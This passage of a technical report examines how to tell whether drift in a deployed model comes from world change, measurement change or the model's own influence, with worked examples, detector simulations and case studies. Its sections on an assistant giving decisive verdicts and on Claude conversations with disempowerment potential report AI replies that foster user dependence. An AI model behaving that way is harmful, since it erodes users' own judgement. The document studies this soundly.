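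The proposition extends this to other functions. It assumes that the outcome is a direct effect of the features plus a constant multiple of the prediction. It also assumes that the model is overparameterised, which here means that no function in the class of possible direct effects is proportional to the model's predictions. A model with billions of parameters can fail to meet this definition if the possible direct effects are equally complex.

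The paper argues that the condition should often hold, because there is no obvious reason for the direct effect and the effect of the prediction to have similar shapes. But developers train a predictive model to match outcomes, so if the model has learned a curve, that may well be because the outcomes were already curved. In the numerical example, an account with β = 0 and a direct effect of 2.4x + 0.2x² fits perfectly, so the data cannot test the assumption. The method works best when the model's extra complexity consists of mistakes, and a more accurate model makes the two effects harder to separate.

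The paper's simulations do not resolve this objection because the assumption was true by construction. The direct effect came from a neural network with three hidden units, and the analyst fitted a network of the same size. Recording the predictions helped once the deployed model was more complex than that network.

A language model's reply may depend on details that have no obvious bearing on what the user does later, such as which of two job offers the user mentions first. An analyst could assume that this order is related to the user's later behavior only through the reply. But people may tend to mention the offer they prefer first, and those who already have a preference may be less likely to come back.

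### Decisions with a cut-off

Many systems turn a score into one of a few decisions. Suppose a bank offers an expensive loan to anyone with a credit score below 600 and a cheap one to everyone else. Suppose also that 26% of people just below the line default, compared with 20% of people just above it. Since people who score 599 and 601 are otherwise nearly the same, the expensive loan seems to add six percentage points to the default rate. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

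Proposition 6 of *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* extends this result to everyone, on the assumption that the outcome is separable:

Y = g₁(X) + g₂(Ŷ) + noise.

Here g₁ is a smooth function of continuous features, and Ŷ takes at least two values. Among people who get the same decision, g₂ is constant, so any change in average outcomes as the score rises must come from g₁. The analyst can trace the slope of g₁ on each side of the cutoff, and the jump at the cutoff gives the effect of the decision. If 12% of people with a score of 700 default on cheap loans, the method predicts that 18% would have defaulted on expensive loans.

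Separability means that the decision has the same effect on everybody. Without it, the six points apply only near the line. People with a score of 700 may be able to pay higher interest without difficulty, but the bank never gave any of them an expensive loan, so its records of them cannot confirm or refute the 18%. The paper recommends updating a model gradually in such cases, because conclusions depend more on assumptions the further a new model moves from the old one.

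The smoothness assumption can also fail, for example, if another lender uses the same cut-off or if applicants learn where it is and find ways to score 601. Analysts can look for signs of this, such as a sudden change in income at the cut-off or an unusual number of people just above it, but they cannot check features that nobody recorded.

A sound estimate explains drift only when the analyst combines it with a count of changed decisions. Moving 5% of the bank's customers, all with scores near 600, from cheap loans to expensive ones adds about 0.3 percentage points to its default rate. If the rate has risen by two points, the other 1.7 must have come from something else.

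### An outside variable that moves the replies

Economists have long used outside variables to separate supply from demand. Suppose the good in Koopmans's market is coffee, and a frost destroys part of the harvest. The supply line moves, but the frost gives people no reason to want more or less coffee at a given price, so the crossing point moves along the demand line. If the price goes up by two dollars and sales fall by ten tonnes, demand falls by five tonnes for each dollar the price rises. Economists call the frost an instrument, which has to affect supply and must affect how much people buy only through the price.

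In control engineering, an outside signal serves the same purpose. The theorem by Gustavsson and colleagues also implies that the data identify the process under any feedback rule if there are as many independent outside signals as process inputs and the signals vary enough.

For the assistant, the instrument could be a hardware fault that forces the company to use a smaller, less decisive model for a week. If the fault leads to 10,000 fewer verdicts and 2,000 fewer requests the following week, the estimate is 0.2 requests per verdict. But a smaller model is probably worse in other ways, and if its mistakes caused 1,000 of the lost requests, the true figure is 0.1. We can confirm from the log that verdicts fell when the fault occurred, but not that the fault affected demand only by reducing verdicts.

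To show how users respond to the model, the instrument also has to change the model's replies. A wave of layoffs comes from outside the loop, but it changes the number of requests, so it only shows how the model responds to requests, which the company can already see in its log.

The behaviour of a user's friends may look like an outside variable, but usually it isn't one. Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in a 1993 paper, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Let Yᵢ be how often a person asks the assistant for decisions and Xᵢ how unsettled their life is, and let Ȳ and X̄ be the averages for their group of friends. Suppose that friends copy each other:

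Yᵢ = Xᵢ + 0.5Ȳ.

Averaging over the group gives Ȳ = X̄ + 0.5Ȳ, so Ȳ = 2X̄. Putting this back into the equation gives

Yᵢ = Xᵢ + X̄.

The same equation can arise if nobody copies anybody but having friends with unsettled lives makes a person's own life harder. The group's average behaviour is a fixed multiple of its average circumstances, just as verdicts are a fixed multiple of requests, so measuring the behaviour as well adds no information. This matters for drift because word of mouth is one of the main ways a model can change who uses it.

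### Why dividing up the drift does not explain it

Some monitoring methods divide drift into parts, and it is easy to mistake the parts for causes. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard formula for a model whose performance differs between two settings, 0 and 1:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the cases in each setting, ℓ is the model's error, and Z₀ and Z₁ are the average errors for a given kind of case. The part in brackets is the covariate shift, or input shift, which measures how much the average error would change if only the mix of cases changed. The rest is the outcome shift, which measures how much the error changed for cases of the same kind.

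The formula also applies to two periods. Suppose that last year three quarters of an assistant's questions were about careers and the rest were about purchases, and that users marked 10% of the career answers and 20% of the purchase answers as unhelpful. The average was 12.5%. This year the two topics are equally common, and the rate is still 10% for careers but has risen to 30% for purchases, so the average is 20%. With last year's rates and this year's mix, the average would have been 15%. The input shift therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the rise, and the outcome shift accounts for the other 5.

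We cannot identify a cause from either number, even if the model has not changed. People may be asking more about purchases because prices went up, or because the assistant's confident recommendations attracted shoppers. They may be less satisfied with the answers because there are more products to choose from, or because last year's recommendations disappointed them.

Singh and colleagues' own method, SHIFT, goes further by searching for groups of cases where performance fell sharply and for variables that might explain the fall. A human expert must still determine the root cause. In one test, they trained a model to predict readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it at another hospital, where its accuracy was 6.1% lower. Accuracy fell by 15.4% in one group, which made up about 42% of the second hospital's patients. SHIFT pointed to the number of emergency department visits as the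 leading explanation for both input and outcome shift.

The researchers then looked into how the hospitals had produced their data and found that the hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After a correction, the method no longer found a significant drop in any group due to input shift. The method had shown the researchers where to look, but they had to investigate the data extraction to find that the cause was a measurement change.

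Knowing where a problem lies can be enough to fix it. Singh and colleagues also studied a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska and tested on data from Louisiana. When they updated it only for the affected group and only for demographic variables, its score rose from 69.2 to 74.8 on a standard measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Retraining it for everybody gave 73.0. Such a repair does not help an operator who needs to know whether the model is changing its users, because the repaired model may go on changing them.

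### What weaker assumptions still deliver

An analyst who can't defend an assumption strong enough to determine b may still be able to limit its range, which is known as partial identification. In the earlier proof, the bank gave everyone with a certain file a high-risk rating, and 30% of them defaulted. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted with a low-risk rating. If a cheaper loan never causes anyone to default, at most 30% would have. The high-risk rating therefore raised the default rate by between 0 and 30 percentage points, a range that includes the true effect of 20.

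In the assistant's case, knowing just the sign of b would be useful. Suppose other evidence shows that verdicts never reduce demand, so b cannot be negative. With k at 0.5 and a + bk at 1.02, a can be at most 1.02. This rules out the damping account, where b is −0.2. The operator still doesn't know how much of the growth the model causes, but does know that giving fewer verdicts will not make requests grow faster.

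A limit on a narrows the range further. If interest would never fade by more than 10% a week without the model's influence, a is at least 0.90 and b is at most 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. Without verdicts, weekly requests would then change by between −10% and +2% each week. Starting from 100,000, they would reach between 28,000 and 127,000 after twelve weeks. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width comes from the assumptions and not from sampling error.

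The analyst can also put bounds on how much the world's contribution to weekly growth, a, changed when the company changed its reply rule, instead of assuming that it stayed constant. If a moved by no more than 0.03 in either direction at the release, the formula (0.06 − Δa)/0.3 puts b between 0.1 and 0.3. The analyst could base the limit of 0.03 on how much growth varied during earlier periods when k was constant, although a quiet year does not rule out a sudden shock. An operator who cannot defend any particular limit can instead calculate how much a would have had to change if verdicts had no effect. In this case, it would have had to add six percentage points to weekly growth at the release.

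## Simulations in which the cause of drift is known

An operator of a real system cannot check whether an explanation of drift is correct, because the log does not record quantities such as a and b. In a simulation, the experimenter sets these quantities and can therefore check whether a monitor identifies the right cause. The experimenter also chooses which complications to leave out, so a monitor's failure in a simulation is stronger evidence than its success.

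### Checkerboard detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues built checkerboard detection, a detector for systems that sort a stream of cases into classes. It switches predictions back and forth on a fixed schedule. In their basic set-up, each case has one feature, a number between −1 and 1, and belongs to class 0 or class 1.

In the first stage, a fixed pattern replaces the model. It predicts class 1 for cases above zero and class 0 for cases below, and the two halves swap predictions every 1,000 cases. In the second stage, the analyst compares the first 100 cases of each 1,000-case period with the last 100 to measure how the density of each class changed where the pattern classified it correctly and where it classified it incorrectly. In the third stage, a significance test (the Mann–Whitney U test) compares these two sets of changes. If density has shifted along with the predictions, the detector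 reports performative drift.

Suppose the cases are loan applications, class 1 means creditworthy, and every approval encourages similar people to apply. Creditworthy applicants will become more common above zero while the pattern is to approve applications there, and below zero after the swap. A recession may also change who applies, but its effects are unlikely to reverse every 1,000 applications.

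The researchers tested the detector on artificial streams made up of clusters of similar cases. Whenever a prediction matched the value that triggers feedback in a cluster, they changed the chance of drawing more cases from that cluster, by an amount that depended on a strength parameter σ. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run.

In one version the loops were self-negating, meaning that a matching prediction made similar cases rarer. The detector raised an alarm in every run at σ = 0.01, in half of them at 0.001 and in 4% at 0.0001. It also raised an alarm in 10% of runs without feedback, so an alarm at the weakest setting was not evidence of feedback. Across all the experiments, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, since false alarms are a common problem in drift detection. But they had set the significance threshold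 at 1%, and a 20% false-alarm rate is high if the operator responds to an alarm by withdrawing the model.

Sudden outside changes, which moved every cluster at once, did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual movement also did little harm on average, but the paper describes a case in which it would mislead the detector. If a cluster happens to drift across the zero line before a period ends, the density changes just as it would under feedback, and the detector may report feedback that does not exist or miss feedback that does. Longer periods raise the detection rate by giving feedback more time to build up, but they also give clusters more time to drift across the line. To choose a good length, the operator needs to know roughly how fast the world changes, which is part of what the operator wanted to find out.

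No data set with known performative drift existed, so the researchers added artificial feedback to three real data sets. On records of water quality and loan applications, the detector was nearly perfect at every feedback strength except the weakest. On credit card transactions it failed at every strength, which the researchers attribute to class imbalance, since only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, about five in six windows of 100 transactions would contain no fraud.

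The detector also needs the checkerboard to receive most of the cases. In another test, the researchers sent a random share of the cases to an ordinary model, which always predicted class 1 above zero and class 0 below, and sent the rest to the checkerboard. The detector found the feedback in every run when the ordinary model got no cases, in 58% of runs when it got a quarter of them, and in 4% when it got half. The ordinary model's fixed predictions quickly pushed the stream into a steady state, in which the cases on each side of zero belonged mostly to the class the model predicted there. The data then stopped drifting, although the model was still keeping them in that state.

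The best time to test for feedback is therefore soon after deployment. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest having the checkerboard classify all the cases at first, then gradually handing them over to the model. This means deliberately misclassifying real cases, which they accept may be infeasible or unethical in some settings.

### Detectors that only watch

The same researchers compared the checkerboard with two standard detectors that do not intervene. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data and raises an alarm when the averages of its older and newer parts differ significantly. DDM (drift detection method) raises an alarm when a model's error rate goes up.

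When the ordinary model handled all the cases, ADWIN reliably detected drift at every feedback strength except the weakest. It did better than the checkerboard and required no deliberate misclassification. But like other ordinary drift detectors, ADWIN cannot distinguish drift caused by a recession from drift caused by a feedback loop.

DDM failed to detect the feedback at any strength. The model predicted class 1 above zero and class 0 below zero, and the loop made each class more common where the model predicted it, so the error rate fell. An operator who relied on DDM would have thought the model was improving while it was changing its own data.

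An operator could run ADWIN continuously and start the checkerboard only after an alarm, but by then the stream might be close to its steady state. The operator would then probably have to take most of the cases away from the model to learn anything.

### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

Checkerboard detection tests whether a model changes its data. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses the related problem of how to tell whether a model has become less accurate when it influences the outcomes used to judge it. In the paper's simulation, a model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. A clinician sees the predictions and decides whether to schedule the appointment.

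The researchers measured accuracy by positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return, and negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not. The clinicians' decisions distort both measures.

Suppose the model flags 200 patients as likely to return if they get no appointment, and 60% of them would. Clinicians give appointments to the 100 who look most at risk, 80 of whom would otherwise have returned. The other 100 get no appointment, and 40 return. The hospital's records of patients without appointments then show a positive predictive value of 40%, although the true figure is 60%.

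The same habit makes the negative predictive value look too good. Suppose 90% of 200 unflagged patients would stay out of hospital without an appointment. If clinicians give appointments to the 50 who worry them most, 95% of the remaining 150 may stay out. A good model can therefore appear to flag too many people, and a deteriorating model can appear reliable about the patients it does not flag.

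Feng and colleagues compared three criteria for raising an alarm. The first requires the two predictive values to stay above set limits in the population as a whole, and the second requires this in each of several predefined groups. The third and strictest allows predicted risks to be more extreme than the true risks by only a small margin in any group. A prediction of 90% for patients whose true risk is 70% would violate it.

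They applied each criterion to data in which clinicians chose freely and usually followed the model, and to data in which a lottery with known odds assigned the appointments. The lottery still favoured the option with the lower predicted risk, but less strongly than the clinicians did. Under the simulation's formulas, a patient whose predicted risk was 30 percentage points lower with an appointment than without one had an 86% chance of getting one from the clinicians and a 65% chance in the lottery.

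Each procedure kept a running total of shortfalls in performance and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. The researchers set the limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points, with one new patient at each. At time point 500 they changed the true risks by 10 or 20 percentage points. The change applied to all groups or just one, and only to patients with an appointment or only to those without, for a total of twelve settings.

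The simulations also included a naive monitor, which used the clinicians' data without correcting for the clinicians' choices. Its results were highly erratic. When the whole population changed, it was the fastest monitor, but it had a head start because deploying the model had already lowered the observed positive predictive value. In some other settings it was among the slowest.

Lottery data sped up detection only when the change affected patients with appointments. When it affected patients without them, detection was slower than with the clinicians' data, because the clinicians left more patients without an appointment and so produced more evidence about that option. Randomisation removes the bias, but it can also assign fewer patients to the option affected by the change.

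Of the criteria that allowed for the clinicians' choices, the third was consistently the most powerful, and it worked about as well on the clinicians' data as on data from the lottery. Feng and colleagues conclude that using it without a lottery is a reasonable strategy for this model. The criterion does not require overlap, but it does assume conditional exchangeability, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the clinician's choice is unrelated to how each patient would fare under either option. This assumption fails if a doctor schedules an appointment because a patient seems confused but does not record the reason, and the data cannot reveal the failure. In the simulation, the choice depended only on the model's predictions, so the assumption was true by construction.

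An alarm from any of these procedures shows that predictions have become less accurate, but a quality assurance team still has to find out why. Feng and colleagues also list other ways the model could distort the evidence, but do not simulate them. Patients may leave a hospital whose model they distrust, and insurers may change what they cover based on a patient's predicted risk. Hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model has labelled high-risk.

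### When recording predictions does harm

Correcting for a model's influence requires a record of its predictions, but that record can also mislead, as it did in the census simulation in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. A small example shows how a regression that uses the old model's predictions can do worse under a new model than one that omits them.

Suppose a person's features contribute 50 to an outcome, the old model also predicts 50, and the prediction adds half its own value to the outcome (α = 0.5). The outcome is 75. Both regressions give 75, because the regression without predictions multiplies the contribution of the features by 1.5 and the regression with predictions multiplies the prediction by 1.5. A new model then predicts 30 for the same person, and the outcome falls to 50 + 15 = 65. The regression without predictions still gives 75, an error of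 10. The regression with predictions gives 45, an error of 20.

More generally, if the two models' predictions differ by d, the error is αd for the regression without the predictions and d for the regression with them. Including the predictions increases the error whenever α is less than one, and increases it most when predictions have no effect. This problem cannot be detected from the old data, because both regressions fit those data equally well.

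The researchers trained the new model on randomly shuffled labels to make it very different from the old one. They then repeated the test with three changes to the old model, each made separately: adding random noise to its predictions, giving it squares and products of the features as extra inputs, and rounding its output. These changes correspond to Propositions 4, 5 and 6. In all three cases, the regression that used predictions did as well as one trained directly on data from the new model, while the errors of the regression without predictions grew with α.

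The simulation had no world change. The population and the direct effects of its features were the same before and after the switch, so the new predictions caused the whole shift. Even an analyst who has estimated α correctly cannot assume that a real population and these effects will stay the same over a year.

### Do different causes leave different patterns?

A more recent simulation seems to contradict the proofs. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) reports that drifts with different causes leave distinct patterns in the data. If so, an analyst might be able to identify the cause from the pattern.

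The CaDrift generator produces a stream of cases from a causal graph, which specifies how some variables affect others and how they determine a class label. The researchers used three graphs and streams of 20,000 cases, and changed one part of the graph every 2,000 cases. After each change, they measured how much the distribution of the inputs had changed, how much the relationship between inputs and label had changed, and how much accuracy a continuously learning classifier lost.

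| What changed in the graph | Distribution of inputs | Relationship between inputs and label | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable with no causes in the graph (exogenous drift) | Changed | Changed | Low to moderate |
| How one input depends on others (endogenous drift) | Changed | Changed | Moderate to high |
| A common cause of inputs and label (confounder drift) | Changed | Changed | Moderate |
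| How the label depends on its causes (target drift) | No change | Changed | Moderate to high |
| Which variables affect which (structural drift) | Varied | Varied | Varied |

The first three rows can be hard to tell apart because they differ only in the loss of accuracy, and the ranges overlap. Target drift differs from them because the inputs stay the same, but it can also be hard to notice. In one graph, the label affected some of the inputs, so the classifier could use those inputs to predict the label, and target drift reduced its accuracy only slightly.

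CaDrift also contains no feedback from the model. Its graphs have no loops, a schedule fixes every change in advance, and the classifier's predictions never affect later cases. Fybish and Susnjak use "endogenous" for shifts that result from deploying a model, but Barboza and colleagues use it for a change in how one variable in the graph depends on others. All five kinds of drift in the table are world changes.

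The simulation therefore cannot show that model-caused user change leaves a distinct pattern, and the proofs give a reason to doubt that it does. Any statistic calculated from the assistant's log, including measures like those in the table, must behave identically under the world account and the feedback account.

The simulation also does not contradict the proofs. Barboza and colleagues knew the cause and recorded the pattern it produced, whereas an operator has to infer the cause from a pattern that several causes may produce. They note that distinct patterns do not necessarily make the changed mechanism identifiable from observations, and they suggest instruments or data from interventions as possible remedies. When they made two changes at once, traces of both often remained visible, but they leave separating the two to future work.

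The patterns can still help narrow down the cause. If users' inputs look the same as before but their outcomes have changed, an influx of a new kind of user is probably not the reason, provided the log records the features that would distinguish those users.

### Retraining without a diagnosis

An operator may object that the cause of drift does not matter as long as regular retraining keeps the model accurate. The theory of performative prediction partly supports this. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. In the toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining converged to such a model, with θ = 0.3 and a rate of 80% among people with X = +1.

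At that point the drift stops, but the settled data don't identify its cause. If the world's contribution μ were 0.3 instead of 0.24, and the performative effect ε were zero instead of 0.2, the same model would still fit best and the rate would still be 80%. An operator with only these data cannot tell whether the model is responsible for six of those percentage points or for none. The assistant's operator could likewise end up with a model that predicts requests for decisions very accurately while making its users more dependent.

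A stable model may not have the lowest possible error, either. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it produced itself. If the error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), its average in the toy example is

0.25 − 0.48θ + 0.6θ².

This is 0.160 for the stable model and reaches its minimum, 0.154, at θ = 0.4. The optimal model gives people with X = +1 a score of 90%, although the outcome occurs in only 82% of them. Its exaggerated scores push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. If the outcome is default on a loan, the bank gets this lower error by causing more of its high-risk customers to default.

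When the world also changes, the stable model moves, and Lee and Zrnic calculate how far retraining can fall behind it. In the toy example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.06 to 0.012. If half of the data came from a source that did not respond to the model, the factor would be 0.1. With that factor, if outside changes moved the stable model by 0.01 per round, the retrained model would stay about 0.011 behind it. In general, under the conditions given earlier, the total excess loss compared with always using the current stable model is at most proportional to the initial distance plus the total distance the stable model moves.

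Another simulation was based on the credit records of 30,000 people. Some simulated applicants changed their features to improve their scores, while an outside group did not respond to the model. The outside group's share of the data shrank at different rates across runs. When that group changed at random every round, retraining did best if the group's share shrank quickly. When the group stayed the same, the order reversed, and retraining did best if the whole population belonged to the group.

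The same procedure can therefore do well or badly depending on the cause of drift, even though it doesn't distinguish between causes. If a retrained model keeps falling behind, the world may be changing too fast or people may be responding to the model too strongly. More frequent retraining could help in the first case but reinforce the feedback in the second. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) also warns that incremental learning, a standard way of adapting to drift, may be ineffective when the model itself is the cause.

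The right response to drift can vary even when all of the drift comes from outside. Barboza and colleagues paired their classifier with the drift detector DDM so that it could discard what it had learned after an alarm. They suggest that discarding is essential when the new data contradict the old, but that continued learning works better when the new data are merely unfamiliar. In streams with more complicated relationships, DDM seemed to give no advantage, and its alarms appeared to worsen the immediate loss of accuracy.

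Lee and Zrnic also analyse methods that aim for the optimal model instead of the stable one. These methods deploy altered versions of the model to measure how it affects the data. One method shifts the model's parameters slightly in a random direction for half of the population and in the opposite direction for the other half, then compares the losses. Outside changes affect both halves alike, so the difference in loss comes from the models. The operator can use this comparison to decide which way to adjust the model, but not to determine how much of the past drift the model caused.

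## Deployed systems whose drift could not be explained from their records

Researchers who study a deployed system have only its records. Two studies from 2026, one of a chat assistant and one of an AI job interviewer, show how much they can learn from those records.

### A year of feedback on Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which a user might come to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions for them. In one pattern, users asked the AI what to write to someone they were dating, appeared to send its script word for word, and came back for the next message.

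Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which it keeps longer. They sampled 563,612 of these, about 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and 6,475 from part of November. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential stayed below 10% but rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time.

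The researchers applied the same classifier to the whole sample, so a change of classifier did not cause the rise. The table matches the explanations they considered to the causes of drift.

| Explanation | Cause of drift | Evidence in the feedback data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations moved towards riskier topics | World change or model-caused user change | The six riskiest topics grew, but rates also rose within them |
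| More users were going through a crisis | World change | Signs of vulnerability rose |
| Users became more willing to talk about a crisis | Model-caused user change if using Claude made them so, otherwise world change | The same rise in signs of vulnerability |
| Different users left ratings, or users rated different conversations | Measurement change | The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84% |
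| New versions answered differently | Model change | The sharp increase came near a release, but the rise took months |

The topic explanation was the easiest to check. Mental health, personal relationships and four other high-risk topics all became more common among the rated conversations, while software development became less common. A change in the mix of topics alone would have left the rate within each topic the same, but the rates rose within the high-risk topics too, so the mix cannot explain the whole increase. However, the researchers used only twenty broad categories, so the check would miss, for example, a change within personal relationships from asking for gift ideas to asking whether to leave a partner. A measured shift in topics also would not show whether the world or the model had caused it.

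Signs of vulnerability, such as bereavement, isolation or thoughts of suicide, come mainly from what users disclose, so their rise suggests that the inputs changed, whether or not the replies did too. By November 2025, about 4% of the rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people's lives were getting worse, because they would not expect vulnerability in the population to follow a clear trend. They could not confirm this from the feedback data, or tell whether the rise came from worsening lives, greater openness or a change in who left ratings.

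The mix of rated conversations can change even if people use the assistant exactly as before. Suppose that in one month 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and 200 of the others are complaints about faulty code. If a better version fixes the code, those complaints disappear. Then 20 of 800 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and the rate has risen from 2% to 2.5%. The researchers suggest that something like this may have happened. They could not compare the trend with the one in all conversations because the older ordinary conversations were no longer available.

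They also examined each conversation separately, partly because of privacy restrictions, so the records cannot show whether existing users began to rely on Claude more or people who already relied on AI joined. The model could have caused either change in its users, but the two call for different remedies.

The timing of the releases is suggestive, but Sharma and colleagues note that the rise unfolded over several months rather than in one immediate step, and they conclude that a release alone cannot fully explain it. This is a reasonable argument against a simple model change, which would alter the replies as soon as people began to use the new version. It is a weaker argument against a model-caused user change, which can build gradually. In the earlier feedback account, where a = 0.92 and b = 0.2, requests hold steady if the assistant gives verdicts 40% of the time. If a release raises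 that share to 50%, requests grow by 2% a week and are 29% higher after three months, and the release caused all of the increase. The researchers allow for this possibility, since they say that new models may change who uses Claude, who leaves ratings and how people behave.

Ratings could also affect the model through training. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, so training on these ratings might encourage the behaviour. To test this, the researchers used a preference model, which scores replies by how well they match human preferences and helps to guide training. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the preference model's scores to choose among them. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The result is some evidence against a strong effect through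 training, but it does not establish what shaped the versions people were using in June 2025.

Another analysis compared each topic's popularity with its rate of disempowerment potential, month by month. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But each figure rests on only about 14 months of data, and any two series that rise steadily over a year will be strongly correlated. Sharma and colleagues add that the positive correlations could arise even if users disliked disempowering replies in every topic, as long as they disliked them less in some topics than in others.

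They do not attribute the rise to a single cause and think several probably contributed. To narrow down the causes, they would have needed data on who was rating, how individual users changed, or how different versions answered the same requests.

### When a new reviewer makes progress disappear

Human reviewers can also produce drift. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026 and scored each recording on nine groups of checks, including delays, interruptions and conversation structure. The researchers averaged the nine results into an index.

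Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, and a third reviewer scored part of one batch. On interviews from the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. B's arrival would therefore lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent stayed the same.

The researchers write each score as

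score = θ_t + γ_r + noise,

where θ_t is the agent's reliability in batch t and γ_r reflects how generous or severe reviewer r is. Within a batch, θ_t is the same for both reviewers, so the difference between their average scores gives the difference in severity. Reviewer A's γ is the same in every batch, so changes in A's scores over time give the change in θ_t. Reviewers who overlap in this way allow an analyst to separate a change of reviewer from everything else that moved the scores. If A had left on the day B arrived, the analyst could not have told a stricter reviewer from a worse agent.

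The raw index rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is no detectable trend. After adjustment for the reviewers, it rose by 0.102 a month. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because the change in reviewers hid most of the rise. An operator who looked at the raw average might have concluded that three months of engineering had achieved little.

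The method assumes that the firm assigns interviews within a batch without regard to difficulty and that each reviewer's severity stays constant. The gap between reviewers A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, which is more variation than chance would produce, so their severity was only approximately constant. However, reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, and that figure needs no adjustment for B's severity.

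Overlap cannot reveal a change that affects both reviewers. If A and B both became more lenient at the same rate while the agent stayed the same, their scores would look the same as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito have to assume this did not happen. The firm could test the assumption by mixing some of the March recordings into a later batch and having the reviewers score them again.

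A single correction for severity also would not work for every measure, because Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation. B was less likely than A to report a critical failure, such as a dropped session. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of an AI judge as a separate reviewer, since AI judges also differ in severity.

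The recordings may have been faulty. According to a note in the firm's development records, a second recording could overwrite the first when a candidate reconnected during an interview. Reviewers could have mistaken the result for a failure by the agent. Problems synchronising sound and video made up 73% of critical failures, and some of these may have occurred only in the recording. Having two reviewers does not prevent this mistake, because both see the same damaged file.

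### Movement that the change log did not explain

From late March to 10 August, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations after adjusting for the reviewers and for random noise between batches. The firm released changes to the live agent on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The index's largest single shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the 12 April release. If the releases had caused the improvement, the index should have been steady between them.

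Zhang and Esposito estimated that the index typically moved by 0.075 standard deviations a week. When they allowed it to jump freely at the three releases and estimated only the remaining movement, the estimate was 0.086. The releases therefore accounted for little of the movement.

The researchers offer three explanations for the rest. Someone at the firm may have changed a setting or prompt outside the code repository, or the supplier of the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name. Both would be model changes. Third, the interviews may have changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. These could be world changes, although the agent could also have affected who applied if candidates told their friends about it. The recordings do not identify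 the job or the candidate, so the researchers could not compare similar interviews from different months.

Other evidence also suggests that the interviews improved, but it doesn't establish why. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which suggests that candidates noticed the difference. The scores also improved most in areas that engineers had worked on. For example, the share of interviews with a problem in the conversation's structure fell from 63% to 23%. Zhang and Esposito think a change in the candidates alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But most of the fall in structural problems came between 9 May and 1 June, when the firm's log shows no release to the live agent. If engineering work caused it, either the April release took weeks to have its full effect or a change reached the agent without being logged.

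The unexplained movement also limits how long an evaluation stays useful. If the firm stops evaluating, the variance of its estimate of the agent's reliability after h weeks is

P + qh.

Here P is the variance at the last evaluation, and q is the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. A weekly movement of 0.086 gives q ≈ 0.0074, and the study's forecasts imply that P is about 0.003. After five weeks the total variance is about 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.20. That is as large as the change in the index around the April release, the largest of the three, so the firm could no longer tell whether a change of that size had occurred.

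The five-week horizon is very imprecise, because q was estimated from only 14 batches and its range allows a true horizon of anywhere from one week to 21. The formula also assumes that reliability drifts a little every week, but the index moved in a few large steps. When the researchers also allowed a free jump in late May, they could not detect any other movement between releases. An old evaluation might therefore have stayed valid for months, or a sudden step might have made it obsolete within days.

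### When a model changes behind a fixed name

An update by an outside supplier is a realistic possibility, because many companies build products on a model that another company runs and identify it only by a name in each request. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a model requested under the same name keeps behaving the same way. The study sent 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, asking models from five providers how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university.

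Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name a year later. The date in its name marks a fixed version. Facchini sent it the same prompts as before. Founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders in 2025, but only 0.37 more in 2026. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over white American founders in 2025 and none in 2026. When the test allowed for differences between individual names, no single change was statistically significant, but the nine effects together had changed (p = 0.005). A repeat five weeks later detected no further change.

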